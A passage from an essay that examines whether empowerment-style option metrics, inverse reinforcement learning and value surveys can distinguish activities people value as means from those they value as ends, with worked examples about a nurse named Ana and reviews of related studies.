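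In simulations where a larger language model stood in for the programmer, the training nearly tripled the success rate on hard problems, on average, compared with training on stretches of code chosen without this rule. In the human study, participants worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same underlying model without the training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

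| | Trained to stop at decisions | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions per person** | about 208 | about 333 |
| **Average length in characters** | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| **Share of suggestions accepted** | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| **Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion** | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) preferred the trained assistant, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The 61% who found its suggestions more relevant could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240).

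Participants accepted a larger share of its suggestions but probably fewer in total (8.08% of 208 is about 17, and 6.18% of 333 is about 21). So they didn't prefer it for doing more of the work. They may have liked it because it stopped in the right places, as Ellis and colleagues think, or just because it interrupted them less. To separate these explanations, a study would need a comparison system that made equally few and equally short suggestions but stopped at random.

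## Whether an option metric can tell means from ends

The papers that propose option metrics use them to guide machines, not to sort human goals. But if gathering options is instrumental and using them is consummatory, a metric ought to be able to do the sorting. The reasoning would go like this:

1. People value a means for what it makes possible.
2. An option metric measures how much a person's situation makes possible.
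3. So an activity that raises the person's score is a means.
4. Pursuing an end uses options up, because choosing one outcome closes off others.
5. So an activity that lowers the score is an end.

Some cases fit this well. Most savers treat saving money as a means, and it raises their score. The score falls when they spend the money on what they were saving for, such as a concert.

### Raising and lowering the score

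The first premise is true if "what it makes possible" refers to the particular thing a person wants. Ana values her bus ticket because it gets her to class, and she would value it just as much if the bus went nowhere else. But the second premise is about the number of outcomes open to her. A means can bring about the one result a person wants while closing off many others. When Ana has an essay to finish, she gives Bea her phone for the evening. She can then do fewer things, so the argument implies that handing over the phone is an end, although she does it only to finish the essay.

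Losing her keys would also lower Ana's score, but that isn't an end. A defender could fairly reply that the argument applies only to what people do on purpose. This rules out the keys as a counterexample, but not the phone.

The third step has a similar problem. Ana's history course opens more outcomes than staying at home, so by this argument it is a means. It is a means for her, but it is also an end. The step would still be too strong if it said only that a rising score shows an activity to be a means, whether or not it is also an end. Suppose a retired neighbour with no interest in teaching or museum work takes the same course. It opens the same outcomes to him, but he doesn't value it for them. At most, a rising score shows that an activity would be useful to someone who wanted one of the outcomes.

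The verdict also depends on what the choice is compared with. Any choice Ana makes about her evening lowers her empowerment from what it was before she chose, so under the fifth step the history course counts as an end. But the course gives her a higher score than staying at home would, so on that comparison it counts as a means. The same is true of the bookkeeping course, which she would hate.

An option metric can classify the same goal differently depending on how many steps ahead options are measured. The history course scores lower than staying at home at one step, so it looks like an end. It scores higher at two steps and so looks like a means, even though Ana's reasons for going are the same.

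The fourth premise captures something about commitment. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues warn that maximizing empowerment may conflict with a person's goal, especially when pursuing the goal limits what else the person can do. Their example is a family that chooses to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays. The parents give up options for something they presumably want for its own sake. An assistant that maximized their options would treat this as a loss to prevent, and Myers and colleagues say they don't want assistants to stop families from having children. The score falls for the parents, for Ana without her phone and for Ana without her keys, and the score alone can't distinguish the three cases.

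### Recording enjoyment

Having the model record whether Ana is enjoying herself would not fix this. "In class and enjoying it" and "in class and bored" would become different states, but the metric would count each as one outcome. If Ana can choose between enjoying her evening and being bored, she has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. She also has 1 bit if she can choose only between a boring talk on tax and a boring talk on filing. If she will enjoy the same evening whatever she does, she has 0 bits.

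This problem arises in any model of Ana's life. Suppose we swap the labels "enjoying it" and "bored" everywhere in the model, without changing the probabilities of moving between states. Her empowerment stays the same, because the formula uses only those probabilities. POWER stays the same if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, and goal-based power stays the same if the list of goals treats the two labels alike. But the swap changes what Ana enjoys, and therefore which activities are ends for her. No rule based only on the score can classify her activities correctly both before and after the swap.

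Ana's likes can still affect a score by changing what she does. In the earlier comparison she couldn't drop out of a course. Suppose now that she can, and that dropping out leads to none of the listed outcomes. She has a 90% chance of finishing history but only a 60% chance of finishing bookkeeping, because she hates it. Goal-based power is then about 2.09 bits for history and 0.92 for bookkeeping. History now scores higher, but only because liking it helps her finish, which is close to Dewey's point about arithmetic. If a strict tutor raised her chance of finishing bookkeeping to 90%, the two scores would be equal again, even though she would still hate bookkeeping.

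Goal-based metrics give credit for having attained a goal as well as for being able to attain one, which could help them recognize ends, but the amount of credit depends on the list of goals. In Heitzig and Potham's alternative to a written list, every single state is a goal. Ana's current state then attains only one goal, itself, and adds exactly 1 to the sum inside the logarithm. An evening with Bea and an evening in a traffic jam therefore add the same amount, and if either were the last state in the model, Ana's score would be log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

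Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, rejected single states as goals because they are too specific and because a list of them would behave badly when someone added detail to the model. It favored broader sets of states, but also recommended that every possible course of events attain exactly one goal, so Ana would attain one however her life turned out. A list could give enjoyable states more credit than boring ones by including them in more goals, but whoever wrote that list would already have sorted the ends from the rest.

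### When a shortcut removes the point

These mistakes matter in practice when an assistant provides a shortcut, which gives a person the result of an activity without some or all of the activity. Myers and colleagues describe good assistance partly as enabling people to solve tasks "in fewer steps", and goal-based power falls with every step of delay. If an assistant could get Ana the history certificate at once, each of the eight outcomes would be one step away instead of two, and her score would rise from 2.39 bits to 2.70, because her evenings in class count only as delay.

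That is the right way to treat a pure means. If the result is just as good either way, a shortcut is worth roughly this much to a person:

*what the activity costs her − what the activity is worth to her as an end*

Ana doesn't value the bus ride as an end, so she welcomes a lift whenever it saves her time or money. In the earlier figures for the history course, she valued the enjoyment at 3 and the fees and tiredness at −5. A shortcut to the certificate would therefore leave her 2 better off, even though she enjoys the course. If the course were free and she valued the tiredness at only −1, the shortcut would leave her 2 worse off. The metric gives the same result in both cases because it counts the time saved but ignores what that time was worth to her.

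The result is often worse. If Ana got the certificate without the learning, she couldn't teach well. An option metric could detect this loss if the model included what she knows and covered a long enough period to include the jobs she would fail to get or keep.

*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, includes examples of both kinds of loss. One developer was wary of shortcuts in which AI does all the work and people miss the chance to learn by doing. A good metric could count this lost learning. Another developer did not want AI to write code because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". No option metric would count the lost enjoyment unless it also made the programmer less capable.

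The survey also shows that people use AI even for work they care about. Among developers who rated coding, 97% said it matched their interests or professional identity, compared with 31% for documentation. When a task matched a developer's identity one standard deviation more closely, the developer was slightly less open to AI support (by 0.09 standard deviations) but reported using AI more (by 0.15). Choudhuri and colleagues think that developers protect their ownership of such work while using AI to refine their craft. Many also wanted to hand over the tedious parts. One asked for help with test cases and other routine code that they knew how to write but didn't want to. The associations are small and come from one company, and a task can match someone's identity without being enjoyable. Still, the findings suggest that people often welcome help with some parts of a task but not others.

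The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained uses predictability to separate what it should do from what it should leave to the user, but predictable actions aren't always tedious. A pianist playing a piece she has practised for months is almost perfectly predictable, note by note, but she wouldn't want a machine to finish it for her. Ellis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to assistants that notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it automatically. Ana would be glad if such an assistant bought her bus ticket, but she wouldn't want it to replace her at her weekly supper with Bea, which is just as predictable.

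If a machine dressed wounds for Ana at work, she would lose the satisfaction of doing it well, but a metric would probably count the time saved as a gain. Other workers might have the same problem. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US workers about 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. Tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up, according to an index based on patents, were more strongly associated with creativity, happiness and freedom than tasks less exposed to AI. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, contact in person, relationships and social connection.

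This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Ranjit and colleagues counted differences as small as 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the result for creativity did not hold when they used only the human ratings. AI may also speed up a task without removing what people like about it. The comparison covered tasks done mainly on a computer, so it applies better to Ana's paperwork than to her dressings. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that AI will take the chores and leave people the work they enjoy.

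Bea's help is an odder case, because a shortcut could raise everyone's score. If software found cover whenever Ana needed an evening off, Ana wouldn't have to ask and Bea would keep her own evening. Both would have more options, but, as with Dan's offer, Bea would lose one of her ways of looking after a friend. Some developers in the Microsoft survey resisted AI in mentoring for similar reasons. They saw mentoring as a relationship, and one pointed out that it also teaches the mentor.

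### Helping without classifying

Defenders of option-maximizing assistants can reply that an assistant can help without telling means from ends. A street lamp helps both people walking home from work and people out for a stroll, and a way to distinguish between them would not make it more useful.

Myers and colleagues give a more demanding example. They tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, without telling it what its simulated human partner was trying to do. In all three kitchens, the pair did better than when the partner worked with an assistant that tried to infer the partner's reward. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, the pair scored 91 points, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the reward and 69 when it acted at random.

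The reply is right about cases like these. But the simulated cook doesn't enjoy chopping onions, so an assistant can chop them without spoiling any enjoyment. The game tests whether an assistant can help with pure means, and provides little evidence about mixed goals.

A goal-based assistant may also hinder commitment less than the warning about families suggests. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants an assistant to do one of two irreversible things, but sometimes gives the wrong order. Asking her to confirm protects her from mistakes, but asking too often delays the goal. If she errs one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, the assistant asks for confirmation once and then obeys, which seems about right for an irreversible decision. But their example is easier than having a child, because both orders leave her with equally many later options.

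### A guaranteed minimum reward

Myers and colleagues also have a mathematical reply. They prove that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward a person gets on average:

*√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward*

Here β measures how strongly the person favours better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. The average reward lies between 0 and 1 and is taken over many possible reward functions, which could stand for different people or for one person's different goals. Quadrupling the effective empowerment doubles the guaranteed minimum average reward. If β is 2, for example, an effective empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.16 guarantees at least 0.54.

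The idea of the proof is that a person's present action gives information about the distant future only because it reveals what she wants, which shapes everything she does later. If her actions reveal a lot about what she wants, she can't be choosing at random. She departs from random choice only when some actions are worth more to her than others, so there must be some reward for her to gain.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

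- Rewards depend only on states and are spread evenly over them, so that no state is more likely than any other to be the one a person wants.
- Every state is reachable, given some behaviour by the person and the assistant.
- The person chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with β setting how much more often.
- The metric looks far enough ahead, which means that the discount factor is close to 1.

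The assumption about rewards is the biggest problem for mixed goals. If Ana cares who dressed a wound, the state has to include that, so "healed, dressed by Ana" and "healed, dressed by a machine" are separate states. But for every reward function that ranks the first above the second, an equally likely one ranks the second above the first. The average therefore gives a preference for the machine as much weight as Ana's preference for dressing the wound herself, and a preference for being bored as much weight as a student's preference for being interested. As a result, an assistant could raise the average while taking away something Ana cares about.

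Myers and colleagues note that the argument can also work with uneven rewards if the metric includes a correction that gives more weight to states people are more likely to want. Enjoyment could then count for more than boredom, but only because someone had supplied the information that people are more likely to want it.

The proof assumes that every state is reachable, and uses this to conclude that the distant future doesn't depend on the person's present state or action, once her goals and the way she pursues them are fixed. This is a poor description of commitments that nobody can undo, so the theorem is least reassuring in cases like the family's decision to have a child.

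The link between empowerment and reward may hold more widely than the theorem guarantees. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the theorem to AI agents, with the same assumption about rewards. According to Ellis and colleagues, the study found that effective empowerment was highly correlated with how well these agents performed their tasks. But an agent that completes a task on a website has succeeded however it got there, so the correlation can't show whether empowerment also tracks the value of an activity that someone wants to do for its own sake.

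### Offering a shortcut instead of imposing it

The best reply to the shortcut problem is that an assistant can offer a shortcut and keep the longer way available. In the coding study, a programmer who wanted to write the next line personally could ignore the assistant's suggestion. Likewise, even if Ana could get the certificate at once, she could still take the classes as long as they continued.

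Whether a metric gives an assistant any reason to keep the classes depends on what counts as a goal. Heitzig and Potham point out that their version with every state as a goal can also be read as treating each whole course of events as a goal. On that reading, "take the classes, then teach" is a different goal from "get the certificate at once, then teach". This answers the complaint that a list of states leaves out how a person reaches them. The table applies the three kinds of goal to Ana's history course, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and ζ = 2.

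| What counts as a goal | Classes only (bits) | Certificate at once, no classes (bits) | Ana can choose either (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The eight final outcomes** | 2.39 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| **Every state** | 2.82 | 2.90 | 3.05 |
| **Every course of events** | 2.82 | 2.90 | 3.76 |

If the metric counts only final outcomes, the assistant has no reason to keep the classes once the shortcut exists. If it counts every state, the assistant has a weak reason, because finishing the classes is one more state Ana can reach. If it counts every course of events, abolishing the classes would reduce her options by 0.86 bits. The classes would then be fairly safe, even though nobody had told the assistant that she enjoys them.

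The same metric would protect a bookkeeping course just as well. It would also protect a pointless queue that Ana could join before collecting her certificate, because "queue, then teach" is a sequence of events too. This does little harm as long as keeping every option takes few resources, since Ana can ignore both the course and the queue.

It is not always possible to keep every option, however. If the hospital bought a dressing machine and planned its staffing around it, Ana might be free in principle to dress wounds by hand but never have the time. An assistant that knew this could count the lost option, but it would give the same weight to any other routine the new rota left no time for, including ones Ana was glad to lose. If the college could afford to run only one evening course, history or bookkeeping, the metric would give no reason to prefer the one Ana wants to take.

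## Whether behaviour or people's own answers can tell means from ends

An option metric does not distinguish history from bookkeeping because it contains no information about what Ana likes. An assistant could get that information by watching what she chooses or by asking her. In the first method, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, the observer looks for a reward function that would make a person's choices sensible.

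Often, more than one set of values would explain the same behaviour. Suppose Ana can either spend the year studying history and then get a teaching job, or rest. Studying might be worth 0 to her and the job 10, or studying 10 and the job 0. Resting is worth 4 in both cases, and she doesn't discount the future. Studying and then teaching is worth 10 in total either way, so she studies in both cases, and we can't tell from her choice whether studying is a means or an end for her.

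If the job is removed and Ana wanted only the job, studying is worth 0 and she rests. If she loves studying, it is still worth 10 and she carries on. The removal test therefore works as an experiment, without relying on Ana's guess about what she would do.

A single removal gives only a yes or a no, and Ana may get some enjoyment even when the answer is no. To measure how much, the observer can make the alternative better or worse until she switches. For nursing, the observer should offer her a machine that does the dressings equally well, rather than make the dressings useless.

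### Rewards that arrive early

Some reward functions lead to the same choices no matter how an observer rearranges the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found them while studying reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning machine extra rewards to guide it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how shaping can go wrong using the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The learner loses 1 point for each move, and the trainer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back gains 1 point in total, so the learner does better by repeating these moves forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a learner with rewards of this kind rode in circles around its starting point.

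The remedy is to take the bonus back when the learner retreats. The trainer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds this to the reward for each move:

*extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)*

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a complete route, the extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the learner does. (Without discounting, the final state needs a potential of 0.) The best choices therefore stay the same in every environment. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, could alter the best choices in some environment.

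For Ana, suppose being qualified has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0. Applying this to a student who wants only the job produces a student who gets 10 for qualifying, nothing more for getting the job, and −10 for never getting it.

| | Wants only the job | Loves studying | Gets the job's value early |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studying and qualifying** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Then getting the job** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
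| **Then getting no job** | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| **Resting instead** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Choice if there is a job** | Studies | Studies | Studies |
| **Choice if there is no job** | Rests | Studies | Rests |

The removal test picks out the student who loves studying, but no rearrangement of classes and jobs would separate the other two. This is a less serious problem for the test than it might seem. The student who gets the early 10 gets it for being qualified, however that happens, so she would be just as pleased with a certificate that arrived in the post. A student who loves the classes would take them even if she could have the certificate without them. Shaping hides when value arrives along a route, but it can't make one route worth more than another with the same start and finish. The timing may matter a great deal to the student, who is happy in spring and perhaps miserable in summer, but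 it isn't the difference between loving history and wanting a job.

### What several environments can reveal

Most observers can't rearrange someone's life and can only work with the choices they see. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculated how much those choices reveal. They assume that people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, so how often people choose an action shows how much better it is than the alternatives. Even an observer who knows these frequencies exactly can't determine the reward function, because for every guess about how good each state is in the long run, there is exactly one reward function that fits both the guess and the behaviour.

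Behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine a reward function. If there are 10 states with 3 possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers. The missing 10 correspond to the long-run values of the states. Cao and colleagues describe the basic challenge as disentangling immediate rewards from future ones, which is very close to separating ends from means.

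Economists reached a similar result in 2002, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions. It also allows for a second gap, since behaviour doesn't determine the rewards of things a person never does.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, from two people who share it but live in sufficiently different environments or discount the future at sufficiently different rates. Discounting can separate Ana's two cases. Suppose the job arrives one step after the studying. If she wants only the job and her discount factor is 0.9, the job is worth 9 in advance and she studies. At 0.3 it is worth only 3, so she rests. If she loves studying, she studies with either discount factor. However, an observer would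 need to know the discount factors, which aren't directly visible.

This theorem can succeed where rearranging the environment failed because it assumes that a reward depends on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. The student who gets the job's value early breaks that assumption, since her reward on leaving the course depends on whether a job follows. The theorem also determines rewards only up to a constant, so an observer might learn that studying is worth 6 more to Ana than resting, but not whether she likes studying or just finds it less dull than resting.

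Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact test of whether two environments differ enough in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe a case in which no number of people would be enough, where part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what people do. Ana can't stop the rain, so her choices may not reveal how much she minds it. This seems harmless for sorting activities, because her dislike of the rain itself lowers the value of a wet evening by the same amount whatever she does that evening.

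An observer who can choose the environments can learn much more about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such an observer can recover the reward function as fully as theory allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. A single badly chosen environment, however, can leave the reward ambiguous. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features in different layouts. Teaching a machine in one grid leaves the reward ambiguous, while teaching it in the other gives a reward that works in both. If every course Ana has taken came with a useful certificate, her past choices leave her goals similarly ambiguous.

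All these results assume that tastes stay the same when the environment changes, which is doubtful for mixed goals. Payment can weaken people's interest in what they are doing, so cancelling the job might change how much Ana enjoys the classes. If a goal's total value isn't the sum of the two kinds of value, the observer has to estimate rewards for combinations, such as a course that is both interesting and useful, as well as for each part.

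### Recording a means as an end

A learner can also go wrong by ignoring the future. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she is only thinking of her health.

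A common way to learn rewards is to have people choose between short stretches of behaviour. The learner assumes that people compare only what happens within each stretch, but they also consider what each stretch will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each stretch is a single step, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward for a state equals its whole long-run value, apart from a constant. Such a learner would assign the value of the job to Ana's qualification, as though she wanted the qualification for its own sake. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and long-run value.

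Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. To adapt their example with invented numbers, suppose that packing for a holiday takes a day and is worth −1, the holiday lasts a day and is worth 100, and about 100 ordinary days worth 0 each follow before the next chance to pack. The best plan earns 99 every 102 days, or just under 1 a day. If the assistant has learned that packing is worth 5, it values that plan at about 1 a day and packing every day at 5 a day. It therefore packs every day, which actually earns −1 a day, the worst possible result.

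This depends on an end that people can reach only rarely and a means that an assistant can repeat indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex settings too, but they have proved it only for their simple example. Alice could also both like vegetables and want to be healthy, and then healthier ice cream would be a poor substitute for her dinner.

### Ratings of terminal and instrumental values

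Asking people for their reasons avoids having to infer them from behaviour. The psychologist Milton Rokeach made the best-known attempt to build the distinction between means and ends into a questionnaire. According to *Values Theory and Research*, his survey has two lists of 18 values, and people rank the values in each list by importance. The "terminal" list contains desired end states, such as freedom, equality and peace. The "instrumental" list contains ways of behaving, such as politeness, honesty and obedience.

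These labels don't quite match means and ends. Honesty is a way of behaving, but many people value it for its own sake, and someone may want peace mainly because war is bad for business. Still, if people sorted their values this way, their answers should show it.

Shalom Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, looked for this pattern among 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. (He is not the Schwartz who studied West Point cadets.) Most of the samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Respondents rated 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. A terminal list contained 30 values phrased as nouns, and an instrumental list contained 26 phrased as adjectives. For each sample, Schwartz drew a map that placed values close together if people's ratings of them followed similar patterns. If the distinction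 mattered to people, the two lists should have occupied different parts of the map.

The values grouped by the kind of motive they expressed, such as achievement, pleasure or concern for others, and not by whether they were means or ends. In 84% of samples, each of the ten types Schwartz had predicted appeared either in its own region or merged with an expected neighbour. The method can evidently detect divisions that people make, so its failure to find one between means and ends is some evidence that people don't make it.

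Schwartz had earlier reported the opposite. In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987), ratings from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany separated terminal from instrumental values, and *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) found the same in all its samples. By 1994 he thought this separation probably came from the questionnaire, because people used the rating scale differently when they moved from one list to the next. In the new survey, respondents first picked and rated their most and least important values on each list, which gave them fixed points for rating the rest.

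Schwartz also cites a more direct test by Weishut, who asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, including 16 that appeared in both forms (a hypothetical pair would be "ambition" and "ambitious"). The two forms received nearly the same ratings and correlated with the teachers' backgrounds and attitudes in nearly the same way. Schwartz concluded that the distinction might not be worth keeping in empirical work, since people can treat any terminal value as a means to another and any instrumental value as a goal in itself.

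This is strong evidence against a fixed list of means and ends, and it fits the weaker reading of Dewey well. It isn't evidence that individuals can't tell why they value something, because the survey had no question about their reasons. Two teachers could both give "wealth" a 6, one because she enjoys being rich and the other because she wants to pay for her daughter's operation.

### Interviews about particular choices

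In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) have a language model interview people about their reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend. She wants it to be open for business and to be intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

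The interview starts from a particular situation. If someone offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the model asks about a meaningful choice the person has made and what they paid attention to when making it. It keeps asking until it can describe a value with confidence. The method then selects only the criteria that the person regards as part of living well, and groups them on a "values card" with a title and a short summary.

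Participants also judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what was important about the second. Ana might first look for courses with a good reputation and later realize that she had wanted lively discussion all along. Such judgements could show that something a person took for an end was standing in for another end.

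In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. This is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a flattering account of themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that these values are harder to fake than slogans, because people learn what to pay attention to only by acting on a value regularly. To test whether the interviews set aside the right criteria, researchers could check whether people's answers predict what they do when an activity stops being useful.

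The phrase "not merely instrumental" suits mixed goals, since a criterion can be useful and still count. If Ana says she looks for the dressing that will hurt the patient least, that presumably belongs on a card. But suppose she says she wanted a history course with room for argument, at a time that fitted her shifts, with a certificate that schools recognize. Room for argument would probably be the only one of these on the card. The card would correctly show that the course is an end for her, but an assistant that relied on it alone might recommend a course whose certificate schools don't recognize. The card also wouldn't show how much the argument mattered to her compared with the certificate.

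Heitzig and Potham cite a 2025 paper by Lowe and others as a criticism of building AI systems on goals or preferences, and say it takes the case for values further. They reply that a system based on values seems to need an even better understanding of what things mean to people. This fairly describes what the interviews require. Counting the restaurants within reach is easy, but recognising why a quiet table matters requires some understanding of friendship.

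### Weighting goals by a learned estimate

Heitzig and Potham's own metric counts every goal on its list equally, but they suggest a compromise. The assistant would start with no idea of what a person wants and gradually form an estimate from evidence. It would then replace the plain sum over goals with a weighted average:

*I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) × C(s, g)^ζ*

As before, *C(s, g)* is the person's capability of attaining goal *g* from state *s*, and ζ is 2. The new term, *p(g)*, is the estimated probability that she wants *g*, and the probabilities add up to 1. By changing how quickly the assistant learns and forgets, its designers could place it anywhere between only preserving options and serving a particular person's goals.

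This would break the tie between history and bookkeeping. Each course leads to eight outcomes, with *C*² = 0.6561 for each. Suppose the assistant puts 75% of the weight on the history outcomes and 25% on the bookkeeping ones. History then scores log₂ (0.75 × 0.6561), or about −1.02 bits, and bookkeeping scores about −2.61. The scores are negative because each is now the log of a weighted average of numbers below 1, but only the difference between them matters. If the college could run just one course, the assistant would have a reason to keep history.

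So far, though, the weights apply only to outcomes. If Ana loved history classes but wanted a bookkeeping job, the assistant would favour bookkeeping and ignore how she would spend her evenings. The list needs goals that include the activity, such as "take the classes, then teach". The assistant could then learn to give that goal a high weight and "queue, then teach" almost none, which would improve on counting every course of events equally.

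Weights can even represent a conditional end. In the earlier figures, a healed wound was worth 5 to Ana whoever dressed it, and dressing it well herself was worth another 3. Suppose the goal "the wound heals" has a weight of ⅝ and the goal "the wound heals and Ana dressed it" has a weight of ⅜. If she dresses the wound and it heals, both goals are attained and their weights sum to 1. If a machine dresses it and it heals, the sum is ⅝. If she dresses it and it doesn't heal, the sum is 0. These sums are proportional to her own values of 8, 5 and 0.

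Those weights are hard to find. The estimate gives the probability that Ana has each goal, but the example depends on how much she cares about each. She definitely has both goals, so their probabilities can't supply the weights of 5 and 3. An assistant that inferred the weights from short comparisons might also give the bus ride some of the class's value, and then protect her ability to ride the bus.

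Heitzig and Potham have reason to be cautious here. They designed their metric to avoid relying on people's actual goals, and they cite Cao and colleagues for the view that those goals are impossible to identify. Goals cannot be identified from one person's behaviour in one environment, but Cao and colleagues also show when more varied evidence is enough. A compromise can also limit the harm from a bad guess. An assistant that learned slowly would keep some weight on goals that seemed unlikely, and one that also forgot old evidence could adjust if Ana tired of history.

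At Ana's hospital, nurses have always dressed the wounds, so every wound that healed under her care was also one she had dressed. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with any split of weight between dressing wounds and healing them. If the hospital bought a machine that could dress wounds and let her choose when to use it, her choices would begin to show how much the work itself mattered to her. Until then, the assistant would have to ask her.
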